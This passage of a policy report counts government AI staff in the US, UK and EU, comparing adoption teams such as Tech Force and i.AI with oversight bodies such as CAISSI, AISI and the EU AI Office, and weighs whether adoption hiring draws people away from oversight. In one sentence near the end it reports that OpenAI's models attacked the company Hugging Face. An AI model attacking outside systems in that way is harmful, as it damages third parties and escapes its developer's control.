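NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in the new tests. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials that month, asking them to let CAISSI keep working alongside the NSA and, where possible, publish its research (Budd, 2026). If testing moves from CAISSI to the NSA, an analyst who tracks only CAISSI would mistake the move for a fall in oversight staff.

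The order deals only with cyber capabilities, so NSA testers would not add to the number of people checking whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Some of the expertise for those checks is in the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, and IFP expects the centre to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with them. An Energy Department scientist who spends a few weeks a year on such tests counts as a small fraction of an FTE, and a count of job titles would not include that work.

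The case for including export-control staff is weaker. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts foreign sales of sensitive goods, including advanced chips for training AI. Its officials can affect who can build a frontier model, but most of them examine exporters and buyers rather than AI developers. They belong outside the narrow count, except for any who assess models.

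Planned and disputed layoffs have also made the Commerce Department's staff numbers uncertain. In February, Fortune (2025) described reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and considered the AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, effectively finished. The institute survived under a new name. In October 2025, the White House budget office put that month's layoffs across the department at about 600, while a department official put them at about 440, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The cuts reached NIST and the export-control bureau, but a judge temporarily blocked them. An analyst who subtracted the February or October figures would have counted planned or disputed layoffs as final, and might have left out people who were still at work.

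In October 2026 the White House was also planning to take three senior officials from CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. They would make up 7% to 14% of the centre's estimated staff. They might still do oversight work after the move, but they could be counted in the science office's headcount instead of CAISSI's.

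### The ratio and its missing parts

Tech Force's 500 engineers are about 12 times CAISSI's staff on an estimate of 43 people, and 23 times on an estimate of 22. The ratio depends on which staff are counted, so it is worth recalculating under assumptions that favour the oversight side.

| Assumption | Adoption | Oversight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force against CAISSI | 500 | 22–43 | 12 to 23 |
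| Only half of Tech Force does adoption work | 250 | 22–43 | 6 to 11 |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA have 50 testers between them | 500 | 72–93 | 5 to 7 |
| All of NIST's AI money pays for oversight | 500 | 121–172 | 3 to 4 |

The figure of 50 testers is invented for illustration. The last row deliberately overcounts oversight staff. It converts the other $45 million that Congress gave NIST for AI into staff at the same cost per person, although much of that money pays for research and measurement rather than examining developers. Adoption staff still outnumber oversight staff in every row.

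The adoption column is too small in all four cases. It omits GSA's buyers, the Pentagon's AI offices, military posts, any recruits from the talent surge who remain, and the AI teams that agencies already had. The oversight column omits, or includes only a guess at, the number of testers at the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, weapons scientists at the Energy Department, and researchers paid by other employers. Both columns omit assurance staff, so the ratios don't show how many people check the government's own AI.

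Oversight staff would match Tech Force by itself only if the other agencies had more than 450 full-time specialists examining frontier models, at least ten times CAISI's likely staff. This is possible, since the NSA's work is secret, but it would be surprising if the agencies had built a workforce that large within months of the president first giving them these duties.

Missing staff affect the ratio much more on the oversight side than on the adoption side, because the oversight side is so small. Counting another 100 adoption staff would raise the lowest ratio in the first row from 12 to 14. Counting another 100 testers at the NSA would cut it to between 3 and 4. A Pentagon headcount could only widen the gap, so the number of people testing models at the NSA is the first figure to look for when checking whether adoption dominates.

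## Counting both sides in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government probably has more AI staff working on adoption than on overseeing frontier developers, although comparing AISI with i.AI alone suggests the opposite. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while i.AI, the government's best-known adoption team, has about 60 people of all kinds. But i.AI is only a small part of British adoption work, which also involves AI staff elsewhere in government. In the United States, comparing single organizations already shows more staff on adoption, since Tech Force is many times the size of CAISI.

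Both British teams belonged to DSIT, the science and technology ministry, until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and dissolved the department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the Government Digital Service (GDS) was to join the culture department, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) and responsibility for public-sector AI adoption were to go to the Cabinet Office. The government's website now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office. i.AI is part of GDS but works on adoption, so it could have gone to either department. Next year's departmental accounts will show large staff increases caused by these moves, not by hiring.

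### i.AI's staff and its unspent budget

i.AI started in November 2023 with 30 employees, according to PublicTechnology's *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (2024). The following February Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised 70.

| Date | Staff | Share of the 70 promised |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 30 | 43% |
| September 2024 | 43 FTE | 61% |
| June 2025 | 46 | 66% |
| Later, in i.AI's own description | About 60 | 86% |

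The second figure comes from Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, who told Parliament that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence had 43 full-time equivalent staff and was still recruiting. A month later she said officials had paused recruitment in the run-up to the 2024 general election.

Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) reports that the Financial Times obtained the June 2025 headcount and i.AI's spending. In the financial year to March 2025, i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, including £3.7 million on salaries. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT said the underspend was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment". It also rejected claims that i.AI had trouble hiring and said that finding the best people takes time. Slow procedures and competition from better-paying employers would both produce an underspend like this, so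 the figures alone can't show which caused it.

The salary bill can be used to check the headcount. The average i.AI salary was £67,300 in 2024–25. Employers in the main civil service pension scheme contribute about another 29% of salary, according to DSIT's annual report (2026), which brings the cost to about £86,800 a person. At that cost, £3.7 million pays for 43 people, the number Clark gave Parliament. If the £3.7 million excludes pensions, it pays for 55, which is still fairly close.

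Dividing the whole £12 million budget by the same cost per person would have given 138 people, about three times the number in post. Spending gives a much safer estimate than an allocation, especially for a new team. CAISSI's estimated 22 to 43 staff is also based on allocations, so the true number would be lower if the centre had trouble filling posts.

The latest figure, about 60, overstates the number of specialists because it includes designers, product managers, operations staff and civil-service strategists as well as engineers. In February 2026 i.AI also announced that seven AI researchers were joining it on a fellowship, and an analyst would need to check whether the 60 includes them.

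### Adoption staff outside i.AI

i.AI built Consult and Redbox, an assistant that digests official documents, but other teams build and run AI too. GDS, its parent body, handles the government's shared websites, apps and login system. A separate unit called CustomerFirst began work in January 2026 on using AI to speed up whole services, starting with the agency that licenses drivers. The Ministry of Justice has its own AI unit too.

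None of these teams appears in i.AI's headcount, and the wider totals include too many other staff to show how large the teams are. DSIT's core department averaged 3,831 full-time equivalents in 2025–26, up from 2,974 the year before. That number includes engineers, policy officials, accountants and AISI's researchers, and some of the growth came from teams that moved in from other parts of government.

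The best available base for counting adoption staff is the share of civil servants in digital, data and technology roles. It rose from 3.6% in March 2021 to 5.2% in March 2025, and the government wants 10% by 2030. The civil service employs a little over half a million people, so 5.2% is at least 26,000. Most of them run networks, websites and databases, and the share who work mainly on AI isn't available. The base also leaves out most health service staff and everyone in the armed forces, who aren't civil servants. Including their AI staff would raise the adoption total but not the oversight total.

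These counts also exclude contractors. DSIT and its agencies spent £104 million on consultants in 2025–26, double the previous year, and £92 million on temporary staff. At the end of March 2026, the core department had 253 contractors earning at least £245 a day, most of whom had started within the past year. Some may have worked on AI tools.

Including people who only learn to use AI would make the adoption total meaningless. Under a partnership with Google Cloud, DSIT aimed to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030, but almost all of them will presumably go on doing their existing jobs. The number of people with access to a tool is also a poor guide to the number of specialists behind it. More than 3,100 civil servants had access to Redbox in 2024–25, when i.AI had fewer than 50 staff to build and maintain all its products.

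Spending plans show that the adoption side was growing. In its plan for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) raised capital spending on public-sector AI by £38 million, a sum that also covers the National Data Library, a scheme to open public data to researchers and officials. The previous year DSIT had recorded an extra £40.5 million for its "AI Exemplars", projects that put AI into public services. It has since renamed them "AI Frontiers", which could mislead anyone searching by keyword, because the projects are unrelated to examining frontier developers.

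Capital budgets pay for some engineers as well as buildings and machines. In 2025–26 DSIT and the bodies it funds charged £57 million of staff costs to capital projects, covering 748 employees at an average of about £76,000 each. At that average, a fifth of the £38 million rise would pay for 100 people, about as many as AISI's technical staff. Most of the 748 probably don't work on AI, so the average is only a rough guide to what an AI engineer costs.

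The count excludes the staff and money of the Sovereign AI Unit because the unit neither equips the government nor examines developers. DSIT set it up in November 2025 with up to £500 million, and it invests in British AI companies.

### AISI's headcount and budget

DSIT's annual report says the AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to "over a 100 technical staff", and AISI uses the same figure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. Both figures can be right only if almost everyone is technical, but AISI also lists policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper probably applied the technical figure to the whole institute.

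AISI's total headcount is harder to estimate. If AISI had the ratio of support to technical staff that IFP assumed for the American centre, it would have 110 to 117 people, which is probably too few for an institute with three non-technical teams. Dividing AISI's planned budget of £60 million by IFP's American cost per post gives 176 to 229 people. That is probably too many, because AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, although lower British pay would raise the figure. The true total could be anywhere from 110 to 230.

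The official figure of 100 technical staff directly covers the specialists this count needs. Few of them clearly fall outside oversight, since AISI's research areas range from cyber misuse and safeguards to the control of AI systems. Only a team such as the one on societal resilience, which studies how society can cope with widespread AI, looks doubtful under a strict definition of oversight.

The published budget figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because they cover different periods.

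| Amount | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| £69 million | Research budget for 2025–26 | DSIT's spending plan |
| £60 million | Planned research budget for 2026–27 | DSIT's spending plan |
| £66 million | One financial year, not named | AISI's website |
| £240 million | Research money, apparently for the four years from April 2026 | DSIT's annual report |
| £360 million | Total backing, with no period given | The Star |
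| £120 million | Additional money announced in October 2026, with no period given | The Straits Times |

The £240 million is one of DSIT's four-year research totals, so it averages £60 million a year. That matches the plan for 2026–27, which makes £60 million the best figure for AISI's yearly budget before the October increase. DSIT cautioned that it provided the research figures as background for a parliamentary committee, not as a firm commitment.

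The same periods explain why reports disagree about how far AISI outspends its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. At the exchange rate The Star used, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million the centre had during its federal loan. After the loan ended in September 2026, AISI had £60 million, or $80 million, and the centre had $10 million, a ratio of eight. It would be wrong to divide The Star's £360 million total by one year of the centre's funding, which would give a ratio of 48.

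Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, CAISI. If that refers to AISI's 100 or so technical employees, CAISI has at most about 33 people, which fits the estimate of 22 to 43. If it refers to all of AISI's staff, CAISI could be larger.

The gap in funding is wider than the gap in staff numbers, so AISI has more to spend on each employee. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000. Even if all 100 technical employees earned that much, their salaries and pension contributions would cost under £19 million, less than a third of the yearly budget. The rest pays for other staff, grants, computing and other expenses. AISI has set aside more than £15 million for grants, some of which will pay for oversight research by people it does not employ.

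In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Most of the lab's staff will count as adoption staff because they will use AI on the government's behalf, although ministers presented both sums as protection against the risks of AI. Counting both as safety spending would make the increase in oversight funding look nearly twice as large as it is.

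AISI isn't the only British body that does oversight. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on network defence, and with the Ministry of Defence on chemical and biological risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online-safety law, which the government has been extending to chatbots. An Ofcom official who investigated a frontier developer's chatbot would be doing oversight, though rarely of a catastrophic risk. These bodies add an unknown number of part-time contributors to AISI's 100.

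### Whether Britain really reverses the American pattern

AISI has about two technical specialists working on oversight for each person working on adoption at i.AI. The comparison is lopsided because i.AI is a single central team, while Tech Force sends engineers to agencies across the whole American government. A fair British equivalent of Tech Force would include AI staff in every department.

Readers can check whether the reversal holds without an exact total by calculating how many of the 26,000 digital civil servants would have to work mainly on AI for adoption to match AISI.

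| Share working mainly on adopting AI | Adoption staff | Adoption staff for each AISI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 260 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1,300 | 13 |

Adoption staff would equal oversight staff if about one digital civil servant in 260, or 100 people, worked mainly on AI. i.AI accounts for up to 60 of them, so the rest of the civil service would need only about 40 more. Many departments use AI tools, so fewer than that would be surprising. Britain therefore very probably has more adoption staff than oversight staff, as the United States does.

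How many more is much less certain. In the lowest direct American comparison, Tech Force has 12 people for each member of CAISI's staff. Britain would need about 1,200 adoption specialists, nearly 5% of its digital workforce, to match that ratio. It may have that many, but the published figures don't show it. A fuller count of American adoption staff would raise the number Britain needs. Britain's ratio of adoption to oversight staff may well be lower than America's, mainly because it funds a much larger oversight body.

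The result also depends on using the same definition in both countries. Tech Force's software engineers count as adoption staff even though some of them only use AI to write ordinary software. Applying that rule in Britain would add thousands of programmers and could push the ratio well over 100 to 1, but the American count would then also have to include every federal programmer outside Tech Force. It is more useful to count British staff only if they mainly build, buy or run AI systems, and to treat the Tech Force total as a little too high.

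Spending shows the same pattern as staffing, though less clearly. DSIT planned to spend £564 million on the government's digital work in 2026–27, with £362 million for day-to-day costs and the rest for investment. If more than about 11% of that went on AI, the government's central digital team alone would outspend AISI. Much of the money pays for projects such as the single login for public services and a government app, so the AI share could be above or below 11%. DSIT's budget changes favoured adoption more clearly. It planned to raise its investment in public-sector AI by £38 million in the same year that it cut AISI's research budget by £9 million, and it reversed neither decision before ministers announced the October money.

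### The EU AI Office, unit by unit

In the European Union the count starts from the AI Office and its six units. About 40 of its more than 140 staff work on AI safety, as Agence Europe reported. The 40 might all belong to the AI Safety unit, or they might include safety specialists in the Regulation and Compliance unit. The possible totals are:

| Reading of the figure | Oversight staff | Staff in the other four units |
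|---|---|---|
| The 40 include everyone doing oversight | 40 | 100 |
| The 40 are the safety unit, and the other five units are equal in size | 60 | 80 |
| The 40 are the safety unit, and the compliance unit is just as large | 80 | 60 |

Oversight staff therefore make up between 29% and 57% of the office. The upper figure is generous because it includes the compliance unit's copyright work.

The other four units serve laboratories and companies, so they count as neither government adoption of AI nor oversight of frontier developers. Counting them as adoption would make the office's staff look fairly evenly divided between the two.

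Comparing the AI Office's 40 to 80 people with AISI's 100 also overstates the office's relative technical capacity, because only AISI's figure is limited to technical staff. If half of the office's oversight staff were technical, it would have 20 to 40 people able to test a model. That is close to CAISI's likely total, although the EU has more than six times Britain's population and the office has legal powers that neither AISI nor CAISI has. However, the office has a greater need for lawyers, because its fines have to survive challenges in court.

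Recruitment won't change the balance quickly. If the Commission filled every enforcement job planned for 2027 and nobody left, it would have between 80 and 120 oversight staff, but the number of technical staff would rise by less than the total.

The European figures largely omit adoption because EU institutions run few public services. National governments run the hospitals, tax offices and armies that could use AI, and EU headcounts don't include their specialists. France, for example, has a counterpart to i.AI called *IA dans l'État* ("AI in the state"). The Commission's IT department is also separate from the AI Office. A comparison limited to EU institutions would make Europe look far more focused on oversight than its 27 national governments are collectively.

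Counting the staff of national oversight bodies, however, would raise the European total. France also has an institute similar to AISI, according to The Star. Most other national regulators would add little, since the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for supervising makers of general-purpose models.

### How the figures compare

The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, India, Japan and Singapore, along with France, as countries that have set up institutes like AISI. Australia opened its centre in 2026. An institute's existence shows that a government has started some oversight work, but not how many people do it. The table below leaves out these countries because it includes only bodies with a figure for their size.

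A staff figure in the table is rated good if it comes from officials or a formal disclosure and counts roughly the right people, fair if it is rounded or covers a mixed group, and weak if it is based on a budget or an assumption. Money amounts are per year.

| Body | Side | Staff | Money | Quality of the staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force, US | Adoption | About 500 | No total | Fair: the programme's head gave a rounded figure, which may include some people outside adoption |
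| CAISSI, US | Oversight | 22–43 | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Weak: an estimate from its budget |
| i.AI, UK | Adoption | 46 in June 2025, later about 60 | £12 million allotted and £5 million spent in 2024–25 | Good for 46; fair for 60, which includes non-specialists |
| Other UK civil service teams | Adoption | Probably more than 40 | Part of £564 million for digital work | Weak: inferred from the number of digital staff |
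| AISI, UK | Oversight | Over 100 technical, 110–230 in all | £60 million planned for 2026–27 | Good for technical staff; weak for the total |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance | Oversight | 40–80 | No separate figure | Fair for the lower end; weak for the upper end |
| EU AI Office, other units | Neither | 60–100 | No separate figure | Weak: what remains after subtracting oversight staff |

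## Testing whether adoption hiring takes people from oversight

Tech Force is many times the size of CAISSI, but that doesn't show that it took anyone from the centre. To prove crowding out, an analyst would have to know what staff the oversight bodies would have had if the government had hired fewer people for adoption. Nobody can observe this, so an analyst can only list the ways adoption hiring might reduce oversight hiring and look for evidence of each.

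| Possible channel | Trace it would probably leave |
|---|---|
| The same candidates | Oversight bodies get fewer applicants, or more refusals, when adoption programmes recruit |
| Pay | Adoption bodies pay more than oversight bodies for similar people |
| Hiring staff and security checks | Oversight recruits wait longer as adoption recruits join the queue |
| Budgets | Money moves from oversight to adoption |
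| Ministers' attention | Decisions about oversight stall while adoption programmes get quick approval |

Britain's experience doesn't fit well with the idea that adoption hiring takes people from oversight. The government launched both i.AI, its adoption team, and AISI in November 2023. i.AI missed its staffing target and underspent its budget while AISI grew. The recruitment pause before the 2024 election partly caused i.AI's problems. i.AI doesn't seem to have lacked applicants, since Fudzilla reports nearly 250 applications for a recent set of its posts.

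### Candidates who could do either job

Some people could work in either adoption or oversight. For a post on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI required a year of specialised experience at about the level of GS-12, an upper-middle grade on the federal pay scale, or GS-14 for the senior version. According to CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, that experience could come from building software systems or from AI research. An experienced programmer who had never tested a model could therefore meet the minimum, though CAISI might well choose someone else.

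The recruitment periods also overlapped. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists a research scientist post at the centre as open from 4 to 29 December 2025, and Tech Force opened on 15 December, so for two weeks people could have applied for both.

However, most Tech Force candidates were probably not people the centre would have hired. GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model* (2026) describes a programme for people early in their careers, with no degree required. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reports that the pool in April 2026 had three lists, with 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and 163 others, including product managers. None of the lists was for people who evaluate models.

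Interest in government work also far exceeds the number of places. Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration and wants more AI hiring. Most of those people may not be qualified for either adoption or oversight work, so the two could still compete for the few best candidates.

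Adoption and oversight teams seem most likely to compete for people who already hold security clearances. A CAISI advert for a cyber specialist, reposted on a jobs site, requires a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The same people would suit AI projects at the Pentagon, which was preparing its own version of Tech Force, tentatively named "War Force", according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). CAISI's records of refused job offers would show whether it has lost such people to adoption work.

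Better matching would ease any competition for recruits between adoption and oversight. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warned that agencies could waste time chasing the same people. It suggested a scheme like the one that matches medical students with hospitals, in which candidates and employers each state their preferences. The America First Policy Institute would go further and give CAISI, the oversight body, preferential access to recruits from Tech Force, the adoption programme.

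### Pay

The table compares yearly pay, with pounds converted at the rate The Star used for AISI's top salary. The two i.AI rows come from Fudzilla and *Head of Applied AI Engineering*, a reposted job advert. The company figures come from the salary-tracking site Levels, as reported by Fudzilla.

| Job or limit | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Tech Force, most recruits | About $130,000–195,000 |
| CAISSI research scientist | $120,579–195,200 |
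| Ordinary federal ceiling, 2025 | $195,200 |
| AISI, below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| i.AI, average in 2024–25 | £67,300 (about $90,000) |
| i.AI, head of applied AI engineering | £105,000–115,000 (about $141,000–155,000) |
| OpenAI, software engineers | About $238,000 to $1.34 million |
| Meta, on the same site | $212,000 to $3.7 million |

Tech Force and CAISSI pay almost the same because they work under the same federal ceiling. The bottom of CAISSI's range is about $9,000 lower than Tech Force's, which could sway a junior candidate but is unlikely to sway an experienced one. In Britain, AISI's pay limit is £30,000 above the most that i.AI offered the head of its engineering team, so if pay moved people between the two bodies, it would tend to move them towards oversight.

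AI laboratories compete with the government's adoption and oversight offices for staff much more than those offices compete with each other. OpenAI's reported starting pay is about $43,000 above the federal pay ceiling, and the America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, more than two and a half times the ceiling. Someone who changes jobs for money has a strong reason to leave either kind of government job for a laboratory, but almost none to leave CAISI for Tech Force.

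Model testers may be the hardest to keep. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting for government is difficult, and even harder for testing and evaluation experts, who could easily earn more at companies (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Adoption and oversight more plausibly compete for people who have already decided to give up a laboratory salary. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty", The Star reports. Kratsios wants recruits to come to CAISI on the same basis, and Tech Force makes a similar appeal with its two-year terms. People who come on those terms might choose a job for the work itself. Federal officials pitch the housing department to Tech Force candidates by describing what one engineer can do for housing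 and communities. LawAI thinks evaluation work could attract top recruits because they can rarely get that experience outside government. If so, oversight bodies have an advantage in recruiting some of the people they most want, provided they have jobs to offer.

Adoption programmes do have one financial advantage, because some of their recruits can keep company stock. Federal conflict-of-interest rules often force recruits from AI companies to sell their holdings or stay out of decisions that affect those holdings. Tech Force borrows managers from its partner companies, and these managers take unpaid leave and keep stock they have earned but don't yet own outright. The Justice Department's lawyers approved the arrangement, and 15 or more such managers were in the pipeline in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

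CAISSI could hardly copy this for its testers, since an evaluator with OpenAI stock would gain from a lenient report on OpenAI's model. Ian Hogarth, who helped found AISI, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. Adoption managers can have conflicts too, for example when choosing between suppliers, but they can stay out of purchasing and still do most of the job. Because so few managers are involved, the advantage probably draws very few people away from oversight at present.

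Bonuses could narrow the pay gap with the laboratories. Agencies can add up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay does not exceed $250,600. A CAISSI scientist on $195,200 could therefore earn $244,000 with the smaller bonus, slightly more than OpenAI's reported starting pay. Giving that bonus to 20 such scientists would cost about $976,000 a year, nearly a tenth of CAISSI's funding from Congress.

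### Hiring staff and security checks

Adoption and oversight recruits may depend on the same personnel offices and security investigators, so a large hiring programme could slow other recruitment. LawAI puts ordinary federal hiring at about 100 days and a typical security clearance at two to six months or more. Done one after the other, they would take roughly five to nine months. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, which helps governments recruit technologists, told a conference in November 2026 that candidates take other jobs during such delays. Her group had heard from about 11,000 technologists interested in public service, MeriTalk reports.

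Special hiring authorities remove some steps in federal hiring. Tech Force uses Schedule A, which lets agencies hire without formally scoring and ranking applicants. CAISI has used direct-hire authority, which also removes veterans' preference, the priority given to former members of the armed forces for many federal jobs.

Veterans' preference became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the federal scheme that sets security standards for cloud services. He wrote that Tech Force had not let his team consider other applicants until it had made offers to all the veterans (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting*, 2026). His employer, GSA, put him on leave, and its head rejected his remarks as disparaging to veterans. Waterman also blamed GSA's personnel office, which he said had reviewed only veterans'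 applications (FedScoop, *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans' hiring preference comments*). The problem may therefore lie partly with how GSA applied the rule. A Treasury recruiter replied to Waterman that better training for personnel staff would solve more than changing the law.

The quality of that first screening matters under any rule. FedRAMP advises applicants to describe their experience in very plain language because the specialist who reads the résumé may know nothing about cloud security.

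Veterans' preference probably slows hiring for adoption more than hiring for oversight, because CAISSI avoids it when it hires directly. A strong candidate who isn't a veteran may get an answer sooner from CAISSI than from an agency using Tech Force.

The centre's Frontier Assessment post carried a possible one-year trial, after which the appointment would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the recruit served the public interest. Someone weighing a permanent job elsewhere might reasonably hesitate to accept those terms, even if Tech Force did not exist.

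Queues for clearance could also affect oversight outside CAISSI. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which is involved in the new classified tests of frontier models, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026. Its acting director was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff as the agency rebuilt after the previous year's cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Any model testers in that queue may have to wait behind other recruits. The cuts explain much of the backlog, but Tech Force's cybersecurity recruits could lengthen it if the same investigators handle their clearances. An analyst could test this by comparing how long CISA's and CAISSI's recruits waited for clearance before and after Tech Force began hiring.

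Several measures would help both sides at once:

- Interim clearances let people start work before investigators finish. LawAI suspects that agencies underuse them because they overestimate the risk of a later refusal.
- Agencies can test applicants' skills first and apply veterans' preference among those who pass. Jenny Mattingley, a former federal hiring official, helped run a programme that did so.
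- A body with its own recruiter depends less on a shared personnel office. i.AI advertised for one in July 2026 at £47,355 to £52,090 a year, according to *Senior Talent Partner, i.AI* (2026).

### Budgets

Congress gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first two ended before OPM launched Tech Force, so the programme can't have caused the flat funding. Agencies also pay Tech Force recruits from their own budgets, and most of that money could never have gone to CAISI. The Commerce Department could have to choose between Tech Force recruits and CAISI, but Congress has set aside a separate sum for the centre.

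The centre has benefited from adoption money through its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. If it has to repay the loan out of a flat budget, it will later have less money for its other work.

In Britain, adoption and oversight shared a ministry until July 2026, which makes it more plausible that adoption hiring took people from oversight. DSIT's plan to spend more on public-sector AI while cutting AISI's research budget is the best sign of competition for money in either country. But the cut may not have funded any of the increase, a smaller research budget doesn't necessarily mean fewer staff, and ministers have since promised AISI more money.

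The simplest remedy is a separate and larger budget for oversight. A House bill would give CAISSI $20 million a year. At IFP's higher figure of $454,000 a post, the extra $10 million would pay for about 22 people, which could double the centre's staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, enough for roughly 220 people. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the failure of larger sums to a House rule that limits how much such a bill can add.

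### Ministers' attention

Ministers and senior officials have limited time, and in Washington Tech Force has received more of it than CAISI. Tech Force began with White House backing and a dedicated website, and the OPM director promotes it in public. CAISI has only an acting director, who also heads NIST, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The White House could have neglected CAISSI even if it had never created Tech Force. Evidence that adoption took attention from oversight would be an oversight decision that officials postponed because they were busy with adoption, and the public record contains no clear example. Attention to adoption and oversight can also rise together. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked the software company Hugging Face, Obernolte cited the attack within days as a reason to strengthen CAISSI, and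 Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources. OpenAI, whose models the centre examines, has also asked policymakers to increase its funding.

In Britain, both AISI and i.AI have been close to the prime minister. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister, and i.AI's job adverts describe the team as backed directly by No 10.

Putting CAISI's existence and duties into law would make it less dependent on who in the White House takes an interest. Transformer suggests this stability might also attract better recruits.

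### Estimating how many people oversight loses

A rough estimate of how many people adoption hiring takes from oversight is the number hired for adoption, times the share of them qualified for oversight, times the share of those qualified people who would otherwise have taken an oversight job.

| Case | Adoption hires | Qualified for oversight | Would otherwise have taken an oversight job | People displaced |
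|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| Middle | 500 | 15% | 20% | 15 |
| High | 500 | 20% | 30% | 30 |

Both percentages in every row are assumptions that no survey or hiring record supports. The rows show only how much the answer changes when the percentages change. The estimate also treats all 500 Tech Force engineers as adoption staff. If only half of them are, every result falls by half.

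Losing five people would be worrying for a centre as small as CAISSI. Five people would be 12% to 23% of its estimated 22 to 43 staff, or roughly one of its six teams. In the high case, Tech Force would have absorbed 30 potential testers, equal to 70% to 136% of CAISSI's staff.

The centre could not have hired 30 more people, though, because at IFP's prices they would cost between $10.5 million and $13.6 million a year, more than its whole appropriation. Some might have gone to the NSA, CISA or the Energy Department instead, but CAISSI can lose no more recruits to Tech Force than it has funded vacancies, and it wasn't recruiting at the end of September. If it had money for five recruits, lost all five to Tech Force and found good replacements for four, its loss would be one person, plus any difference in quality between the replacements and its first choices.

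The same calculation for Britain gives a smaller loss. If 20% of i.AI's 60 or so people were qualified for oversight, and 30% of those would otherwise have joined an oversight body, then oversight lost about four people. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

OPM could easily replace the assumptions with evidence by asking each Tech Force recruit which other jobs they had applied for and what they would have done without the programme. CAISSI could also record where candidates go when they refuse an offer. Either would be better evidence than vacancy counts, because a post can stay empty for reasons unrelated to competition for staff.

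People may also move from adoption to oversight. If 2% of 500 Tech Force recruits took an oversight job at the end of their terms, oversight would gain 10 people, twice the loss in the low case. LawAI proposes that the White House give recruits who finish the programme "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire them without a new public competition. That would let CAISI hire recruits with the right skills faster. However, the gain would come two years or more after the loss, and the 2% is an assumption, like the shares in the table.

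### Is oversight short of people or of money?

According to Transformer, the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led alignment work at OpenAI. If that is right, reducing adoption hiring would not help oversight, because the centre would have the same budget and still be unable to make anyone act on its findings.

The opposite view is that too few people can do the work. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that "the AI universe is a very small one". He was talking about the independent auditors whom several American lawmakers want to inspect AI companies, not government staff, but the auditors would need similar skills. A law like the one under discussion in Massachusetts, which would require outside evaluations of catastrophic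 risk about every four months, could therefore take more people from CAISI than Tech Force does, while adding to oversight as a whole.

CAISI's job notices cite a "severe shortage of candidates", but that phrase doesn't show how many suitable people applied to the centre. It is one of the legal grounds for direct hiring, which OPM has approved for technical AI jobs across the government.

Comparing the three bodies suggests that money currently matters more than a shortage of people. i.AI had too few staff and money it couldn't spend, so its budget wasn't holding it back. AISI had a large budget and filled more than 100 technical posts at salaries far below those of the laboratories. CAISSI has a small budget and faces the same federal pay ceiling as a programme that found 500 engineers in a year. Giving CAISSI a larger budget would test this directly. If it received $20 million and still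 couldn't fill its posts after a year, the shortage of people would be the tighter limit, and losing people to adoption programmes would matter much more.

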